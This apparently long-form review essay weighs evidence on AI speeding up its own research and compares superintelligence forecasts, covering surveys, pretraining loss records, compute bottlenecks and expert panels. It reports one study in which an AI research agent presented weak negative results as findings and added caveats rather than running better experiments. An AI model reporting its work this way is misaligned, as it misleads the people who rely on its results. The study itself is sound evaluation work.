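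In an OpenAI survey of its researchers, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount, or 30 percent of its compute, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply each researcher works only about 1.3 times as fast with the newer AI, and overall progress is only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

The survey is better evidence than an emoji poll because people have to name a price. But it compares the newest models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so it leaves out whatever researchers had gained from AI by then. It also covers OpenAI, while METR studied Anthropic. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be slightly higher than the survey implies.

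METR has long been wary of such reports. In a May review, METR (2026) found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its wording and its coarse answer options. METR (2026) also distinguishes speed from value in its own survey of AI users. A researcher may use AI to make twenty charts in an hour that would otherwise have taken two days. That is a large gain in speed, but the gain in value is small if without AI she would have made only the two charts she needed.

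People can be wrong about whether AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, yet they believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. Those tools were much weaker than today's, so the result is weak evidence of AI's effect today, but it is a reason to discount people's own estimates of that effect.

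### OpenAI's pretraining record

On November 22, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, a record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a modern system's intelligence comes from training it to predict a very large body of data, and that other methods mainly put this intelligence to use. He wants developers to adopt this measure of prediction as a shared basis for safety standards.

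The measure is log-perplexity, which is the same as pretraining loss. To explain it, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to the last one. After doing this for every token in a text, the tester averages the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

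Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the correct first token, and so on for all N tokens. A perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69.

OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training. The scores below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each score into the probability the model typically gave to the correct token.

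| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR, covering 13 models since GPT-3.5. They fitted two straight lines, which meet in February 2026. The score fell by about 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

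According to METR, standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Under those laws, each tenfold increase in computation reduces the loss by less than the one before. So a sudden acceleration means OpenAI started using much more computation, found much better methods, or both. The record doesn't show which, and Raschka would like to see the same scores plotted against the computation used in training. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from AI doing research and how much from bigger training runs.

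The factor of seven also depends on an unusually slow starting point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's models had improved enormously in that time, but nearly all the gains came from reasoning and from training after pretraining. The scores are therefore evidence that pretraining began to improve quickly again, but not that OpenAI's models as a whole are improving seven times as fast as before.

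There are also some technical doubts about the scores. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens, and the published scores may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some progress in the slow period and exaggerate the later acceleration. The change couldn't explain the steep fall in 2026, which came long afterward. OpenAI also admits that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz considers this possible but doubts it.

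Pachocki expects the loop to matter more from here. In mathematics, AI went from few notable results to hundreds within months, and he writes that a similar surge of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He makes this forecast with access to OpenAI's unpublished results, but he also has an interest in how people see the company.

### Evidence from competing companies

Tadepalli argues that Google DeepMind's recovery is evidence against the view that AI assistance now decides who makes progress. If it did, the company with the best internal models should pull further ahead. Six months ago, Google DeepMind's public models were far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its new Gemini 4 models are competitive again, although Google's published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like what METR describes at Anthropic.

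Catching up is easier than leading, though. A company that is behind can learn from competitors' products and published papers, hire their staff and concentrate on methods known to work. Google also has enormous computing resources. Its return is therefore weak evidence about how much AI speeds up research at the frontier. Tadepalli accepts that a gap between the companies' unreleased models probably remains. Google's return is better evidence that a small lead in recursive self-improvement can still be closed.

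Results from real work inside AI companies are harder to reconcile with the view that AI research will speed itself up quickly. A model's task horizon is the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons that forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, one extrapolation gives 26.7 hours as of September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the horizons on the companies' own tasks at about twelve and nine minutes. When he compares the same models on both measures, the gaps shrink to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

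Part of the reason is that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear goal and an automatic check, while real research tasks are often vague and depend on other work. Naam discusses the objection that some research tasks may also be impossible, and a model can't reach 80 percent on a set of tasks if too many have no solution. A researcher also doesn't always need 80 percent reliability. If a model succeeds at half of all day-long tasks and she can recognise a failure in ten minutes, it saves her a lot of time, even though it can complete only short tasks 80 percent of the time.

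Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. Anthropic has published less detailed data, so his comparison can't refute METR's estimate for that company. METR has had related problems with its own tests of public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

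## The view that other limits will set the pace

Some researchers accept that ASI is possible but expect a shortage of chips, data, ideas or time to delay it. Even if AI systems did all the thinking in AI research, companies would still need chips to test the ideas, and they can't copy chips the way they copy models. Others think forecasters pay too much attention to what AI can do, because people and organisations take much longer to learn to use a technology well than engineers take to build it.

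### Many researchers and few chips

The growth model in the previous section treats research effort as one quantity, but a company needs both labour (the people or AI systems that do the thinking) and computation for experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one can replace the other. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to computation, a company that minimises its costs uses σ percent more computation per researcher.

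A common formula for research effort, with computation K and labour L weighted equally, is

effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(K × L). Suppose a company starts with one unit of each, then adds AI researchers but no chips.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
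| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 |

Enough research effort can make up for any shortage of chips if σ, which measures how easily one can substitute for the other, is 1 or more. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits the pace of research however many researchers are added, just as a single oven limits how much any number of cooks can bake.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, these figures give a σ of about 2.6, so a fixed stock of chips would not stop AI research from speeding itself up.

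But the companies' models were also growing. If an experiment is informative only when it is nearly as big as the company's best model, the relevant measure is how many experiments of that size the company can afford. The price of each one rose faster than salaries. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments this way, they got a σ of about zero, which means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

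Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year, and no direct figures for research computation. They relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computation as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This comes close to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that their estimate of zero could be badly wrong as a result. The higher estimate fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computation differently. That is below the threshold of 1, but too close to it to mean much.

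Ege Erdil, who was at Epoch AI and now works at Google DeepMind, expects chips to be a real limit. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he argues that most important software innovations seem to work only at large scale, so a company that ran only small experiments would miss them. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* adds a comparison with American manufacturing, where one study put σ between labour and machinery at 0.7. At that value, a million-fold increase in labour raises effort only fivefold, as the table shows. After that, the company would need more chips, and AI could speed up their production only if it were already used throughout the semiconductor industry and its suppliers.

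A research laboratory may not work like a factory, though. Better researchers need fewer experiments, because they choose them more carefully and notice more in the results. They may also learn to predict from small runs what will work in large ones. If runs a thousandth of the usual size are informative enough, the same chips allow a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed gain like this doesn't change whether growth can explode. To change that, prediction would have to keep improving as the models grew.

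In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Hinton and Pachocki, take the possibility of an explosion seriously but call the evidence on computation mixed. They note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, but that nobody has published the data needed to tell whether experiments must grow along with the models. Erdil called his own arguments on this point "not very strong" for much the same reason.

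Tasks that only people can do could also slow the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of tasks that complement one another, and leaves experiments aside. In this model, better AI gets more research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that need a person. If the tasks are strong complements, running more copies soon stops helping, because the tasks the copies can't do limit progress. To speed up research further, AI then has to become more capable, not just more efficient.

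### Ideas that get harder to find

The chip industry has kept up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, only through the 18-fold increase in researchers that Bloom and colleagues measured. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that what each researcher achieves falls by about 6.8 percent a year. At that rate, research productivity halves every ten years. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in every field they examined, so an AI company should expect its own easy ideas to run out too.

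The chip industry had to find and train those extra people over four decades. A company can start more copies of an AI researcher in hours if it has the chips to run them. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year and the compute each copy needs stays the same, the company could run 18 times as many copies after about fifteen months.

For progress to keep speeding up, the ratio λ/β has to be above 1. Chan and colleagues report newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who put it between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else ran short, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. Critics such as Erdil think something else would probably run short.

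Erdil also doubts that the copies will be cheap. He cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse. He estimates that in 2025 computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks such as writing a research report from many sources. He expects the advantage to shrink further as AI takes on work that evolution prepared people to do well. By his estimate, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 had about as much computing power as four million human brains.

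Chan and colleagues estimate that the chips of a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. This assumes that an expert-level AI researcher uses about as much computing power as today's systems. If it has to think a hundred times as long to match an expert, the workforce would be a hundred times smaller. That would still be equivalent to tens of thousands of top researchers, several times as many as any AI company employs now.

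In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses evidence of this kind to argue that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not supported their assumptions about growth. The singularity hypothesis holds that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Each generation of systems would have to improve on the last by a large enough proportion, many times in a row. The process could stop early if new ideas became harder to find, resources ran short or a single step was slow.

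Thorstad also argues that performance often grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. In computer chess, each doubling of computation has added a roughly constant number of rating points, so ratings rose only linearly while hardware grew exponentially. But a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds in expected score, and an 800-point lead means a hundred to one, so a linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in odds. This objection therefore depends on the choice of scale, as Chalmers admitted his own argument does.

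Thorstad's argument is better at showing that we shouldn't be confident in an intelligence explosion than at showing that one is impossible. He wrote before anyone had measured the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which is the kind of evidence he found lacking. But METR's data cover about a year of faster progress, and an explosion would require the gains to continue through many doublings.

### From the best AI researcher to the best at everything

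If AI research speeds itself up and a company builds a superhuman AI researcher, the AI Futures Project expects top-expert-dominating AI, which matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, to follow soon after. Tadepalli points out that METR's findings don't bear on this step, because they concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often accept that AI will automate AI research but doubt this next step.

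People who hold this view argue mainly that a lack of data will limit the pace. An AI doing research can run experiments inside a computer, but it can't work out by reasoning alone whether a new drug will damage the liver after three years, because the answer depends on details of the body that nobody has measured. The AI could design an excellent trial, but the data would still have to come from patients. In other fields the data exist, but an AI can't get them. A good negotiator's experience, for example, is mostly in her memory and in meetings that nobody recorded.

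Epoch AI listed fourteen tasks that make up a medical scientist's job and judged that reasoning alone was enough for six. It was enough for only one of the five most important tasks, which include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials safely. These are rough guesses, and some look too pessimistic now. For example, Epoch AI judged that planning a study of a disease needs more than reasoning, but much of that work is reading, arguing and writing.

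Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that new learning methods usually spread beyond the field where they were developed. Engineers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also worked well for writing and generating images. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple programs. Patel accepts that GPT-6 is still narrow in some ways, since it can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. He expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which would improve nearly everything at once.

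Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that the hard part is defining what to improve. Someone has to turn a vague goal, such as good editing, into a measure that a model can score well on only by getting better at the task, and then find data for it. Patel answers with a study he did with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mostly through better filtering and better ways to generate synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without being experts in any other field, so an AI doing this research presumably could too.

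That is a good answer for knowledge that people have already written down, since filtering can find the best account of a treatment among many bad ones, but filtering can't supply the result of a trial that nobody has run.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says he expects weaknesses such as the need for so much data to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has taken over AI research. Erdil, who debates him there, doubts that automated researchers could make that much progress with fixed supplies of chips and real-world data.

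Kokotajlo's answer is most convincing for skills that some person already has. A surgeon learns to operate from one lifetime of experience, so an AI that learned as efficiently could become as good as she is from a modest number of recorded operations and some supervised practice. The answer is less convincing for knowledge that nobody has yet, such as the long-term effects of a new drug, because even an ideal learner would have no data to learn from. A shortage of data may therefore delay AI that far surpasses the best professionals more than it delays AI that matches them.

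### Work that nobody can hurry

Collecting new data takes time, and time spent waiting limits how much faster thinking can help. If a fraction s of a project can't be hurried and the rest runs k times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs with extra processors. If a fraction s of the original running time can't be sped up and the rest runs k times faster, the overall speed-up approaches 1/s as k grows, but never exceeds it.

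| Share that can't be hurried | Rest runs 10 times faster | Rest runs 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If a tenth of the work can't be hurried, thinking ten times faster makes the whole job about 5.3 times faster, and thinking a hundred times faster makes it about 9.2 times faster. Even if thinking were a million times faster, the overall speed-up would stay just under ten.

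AI research also involves waiting. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. If a new model takes a year to develop, including three months for the final training run, researchers who did everything else instantly could still produce at most four generations a year. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of starting again, or by finding methods that reach the same level with less training. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how much time these approaches can save.

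The formula also treats the waiting time as fixed, but better researchers might shorten it. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in trials. If all the other work became instant, development would still take six years, making it about 1.7 times as fast. If accurate simulations also showed which early trials were unnecessary and cut the six years to two, development would be five times as fast. But a company that needs to know how many patients are alive after five years has to wait five years, unless it finds an earlier measure that predicts survival and a regulator accepts it.

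Waiting also limits the speed of each project more than the number that can run at once. With enough hospitals and volunteers, a hundred drugs could go through six-year trials side by side. The first would arrive no sooner, but patients could then get a hundred new drugs in the time it now takes to produce one.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a more optimistic formula for research in general. It multiplies cognitive labour raised to the power 0.7 by physical labour and equipment raised to the power 0.3. A thousandfold increase in cognitive labour with the same laboratories raises research effort about 126-fold. In this formula σ is 1, so there is no ceiling on how far more cognitive labour can raise research effort. The 0.7 comes from the share of American research spending that goes on labour. It may describe the effect of hiring a few more scientists quite well,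 but it is weak evidence about the effect of having a thousand times as many with the same equipment.

Even a strict limit can leave room for very fast change. If a tenth of all scientific work can't be hurried, science as a whole can speed up at most tenfold, but that would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

### Physical work

Robots offer a way to test how quickly AI masters tasks it can't practise entirely inside a computer. Driverless cars have the longest record. Companies such as Waymo now run taxis without drivers in several American cities, and these cars seem to have fewer serious crashes than human drivers do. On this measure, at least, a machine can evidently become better than people at a difficult physical skill.

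Driverless cars took a long time to develop, even though driving suits machines better than most physical work, because roads have rules and a car has only a few controls. Waymo began as a project at Google in 2009, and rare situations, such as unusual roadworks, still cause trouble.

General-purpose robots are less mature. At the end of November, Erdil predicted that in 2027 AI-controlled robots would be able to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. He is more cautious than most forecasters in this debate, so his prediction suggests that physical work may not lag decades behind. It also suggests that robots still have far to go, because a laboratory technician's job involves hundreds of tasks harder than folding laundry.

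The definition of ASI covers only cognitive tasks, so physical ability matters less for reaching it than for what happens afterwards. An ASI could hire people to carry out its experiments, but their part of each project would still move at human speed.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They consider both technologies "normal" even though they transformed society. They contrast this view with treating AI as a separate species that may become superintelligent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they repeated that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

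They separate several stages that forecasters often treat as one. Researchers find a new method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations eventually change how they work to get the full benefit. The last stage is usually the slowest. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors. On this view, a model's score on a test of medical knowledge is a poor guide to when patients will get better treatment.

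Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. People today can do far more than people could ten thousand years ago, with much the same brains, because they have better tools and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep using AI as a tool that increases their own power, and think a highly capable system gains little power unless people give it access to money, machines and decisions.

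None of this rules out ASI. A system in a data centre could outperform ten thousand experts on every cognitive task while most hospitals and schools changed little. So someone could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will change society slowly and still expect ASI soon.

Slow adoption also does little to limit AI research itself. AI companies can use a new model in their own work without first persuading customers or regulators, and Chan and colleagues note that these companies use their most relevant systems internally first. Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. A software company can change its methods in months, whereas factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors.

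### The 2026 revision

Last month Kapoor and Narayanan, with Rishi Bommasani, announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and restated their position. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They also want society to rely on more than well-behaved models, and they call resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

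The new essay puts more weight on what AI may become. It expects capabilities to keep improving quickly, and it describes plans to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement to give early warning of its effects. It is equally critical of people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and try to fit AI around them.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Someone who expects superintelligence soon may say that it will cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic may answer that drugs will still need years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right but overlooks that people could also reform the trials, for instance by testing more in simulation or by changing how regulators work. In terms of the waiting-time formula, they want society to work on reducing s.

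They also report a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their evidence comes mainly from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

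The agent did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of its papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It tested promising ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never changed course after that. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, it added caveats instead of running better experiments. It left more than half its budget for model use unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

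These were only two papers. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop, but blind review has problems too. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when a leading conference sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the one that is accepted.

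The study is better evidence that a gap existed in mid-2026 than that the gap was "growing", since showing growth would require results from at least two dates. The models have also improved since then. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days, so some of the gap probably remains.

How much this matters for self-improvement depends on how much AI research is open-ended. Patel argues that the field has unusually good measures of success, such as pretraining loss on new text or the time a model takes to master an unfamiliar game. A system could make a lot of progress on these without choosing a good research question. If people kept that job, their pace would limit how much automation could speed up research. For example, if choosing questions and judging results takes a fifth of a project's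 time, automating everything else makes the project at most five times as fast.

### Which doubts hold up

The philosopher Dan Williams sympathises with the sceptics but thinks they often claim too much. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) divides the case for imminent superintelligence into three predictions: AI will soon automate and speed up AI research, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will rapidly transform the world. Williams argues that the best objections leave the direction of these predictions intact and count only against their speed and scale. The sceptics may therefore be right about speed and scale and still have to prepare for much the same future.

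Most of the arguments about bottlenecks describe temporary limits. Chip shortages end when factories build more, trials eventually finish, and hospitals eventually adopt useful tools. Only the claim that returns to research will fade permanently implies that AI would never get far beyond people, and the available estimates of λ/β are slight evidence against it.

Williams also thinks it reasonable to start out doubtful, because changes this large and fast almost never happen. But general doubt has a poor recent record. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with a history of accuracy gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. This doesn't mean that every bold forecast will come true, and AI could be expected to beat forecasts in a field like mathematics, where answers can be checked. But it is a reason to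 give more weight to specific obstacles, such as the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, than to a general sense that the forecasts sound absurd.

### Slowing down on purpose

People could also choose to set a limit. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, wants developers to pause work on better frontier algorithms until their security and their methods for controlling AI are ready, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). "We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2", an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out what he thinks AI legislation should contain and, according to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes steps Anthropic has already taken on its own.

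A pause on algorithms would directly affect the loop, because software is the part of AI development that can improve fastest. But it would be hard to check, since a new algorithm may be a few lines of code on one company's computers. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments prepare ways to verify such agreements and to pause particular research in data centres. They also suggest considering limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period. They warn that a government could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

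## When forecasters expect superintelligence

Most recent forecasts of superintelligence assume that nobody slows AI development on purpose. On that assumption, several well-known forecasters think superintelligence could arrive in 2027 or 2028. Panels of experts mostly expect comparable milestones around the middle of the century. The gap comes partly from real disagreement and partly from people forecasting different things.

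### The range of dates

Many forecasters revised their dates in November 2026, after METR published its study of Anthropic. Patel (2026) explained his new date in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Three days later, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he interviewed Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the revisions but worried that some people were overreacting.

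The oldest figures below come from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers by the research project AI Impacts. The newest expert figures come from a standing panel described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are generalists with unusually good records at predicting world events. The sources for the company heads are *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) and Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

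| Who | Milestone | Probability or date | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts polled by Müller and Bostrom | High-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2040–2050, 90% by 2075 | Published 2016 |
| 2,778 AI researchers | Machines better than people at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | 2023 |
| The same survey | All occupations automatable | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | 2023 |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | AGI | Within five years | By April 2025 |
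| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Superintelligence | "In sight" | 2025 |
| Prediction markets and computation-based models | AGI | Central estimates in the 2030s | Early 2026 |
| Expert panel | AGI, by a strict definition | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, on the same condition | April–May 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | SAR | Likely in 2027 | 10 November 2026 |
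| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | 10 November 2026 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | 13 November 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | 16 November 2026 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | 18 November 2026 |
| Tadepalli | Superintelligence | Unlikely in 2027 | 22 November 2026 |
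| Daniel Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any expert | Above 50% before 2029 | 27 November 2026 |
| Ege Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 | 27 November 2026 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | 27 November 2026 |

Erdil gave a probability of "10-20%" over the next three years, which Patel summarised as about 20%. Patel had expected a debate, but Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities are not hugely different and that society needs a plan in either case.

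### From METR's estimate to 2027

The AI Futures Project forecasts with a computer model that simulates many possible futures. Each simulation uses different values for unknown quantities and produces its own date for every milestone. In August, Kokotajlo, the project member who expects the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029.

In November the project calculated from METR's estimates that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulations in which the speed-up was about 1.7 in November 2026. In the median case, SAR arrives in February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates were later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the rise in most of the simulations that passed the first test.

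They compared the result with several simpler calculations. One linearly extends the recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and interpreting them. Others extend trends in how much work AI does at Anthropic or in how much its staff say AI helps them.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
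| Growing effect of AI on software research for each benchmark point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simplified model of the research loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of them start from data about the same company over much the same months, so an error in that data would shift several forecast dates together. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year only if AI research can speed itself up without extra chips, which Erdil doubts.

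Keeping only the simulations that fit also has a problem. Before METR's report, a speed-up this large was very unlikely under the model. Either something unlikely is happening, or the model is wrong in a way that affects all of its simulations. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusions, yet the February date comes from the same model.

METR's estimate was also very uncertain. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace means AI's contribution could be a speed-up of anywhere from 1.24 to 2.6. A speed-up of 1.24 would have been much more likely under the model, and the case for moving the dates so far would be weaker.

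The project's final forecasts are judgements that draw on all these methods. The forecasts for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) also depend on how quickly automated researchers could make AI good at everything else, which METR didn't study.

### What the panels expect

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters about the future of AI. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a person doing the same work.

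The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying these gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050, and even odds only in the late 2050s. This is a rough calculation because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly, but it shows that "AGI by 2050" overstates how soon the panel expects AGI.

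The panel and the AI Futures Project disagree about how fast AI will improve, and their definitions can't explain the gap between their forecasts. TED-AI has to match the very best professionals, not the 90th percentile, so it should be harder to build than the panel's AGI. The cost limit and the need for a majority to agree could delay the panel's date by a few years, but not by twenty.

Some of the disagreement may be out of date. The panel answered between April 20 and May 11, before most of this year's mathematical results and six months before METR's report. Patel, who said earlier this year that superintelligence was most of a decade away, changed his mind between mid-August and mid-November, partly because of the mathematical results. Nobody has yet published a new round in which the same experts respond to the same evidence.

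The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. Experts on AI forecasting gave a median of 20 percent, and superforecasters gave 8 percent. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18 percent for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

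*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put AGI in the 2030s. These markets are good at gathering scattered information when bets pay out soon. But a trader who expects AGI in 2045 has to wait many years to profit from that bet, which makes prices on distant questions less reliable.

### The 69-year gap in the AI Impacts survey

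Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave even odds by 2047, compared with 2060 in the previous year's survey. AI Impacts asked others when every occupation would become fully automatable, and their combined forecast gave even odds by 2116.

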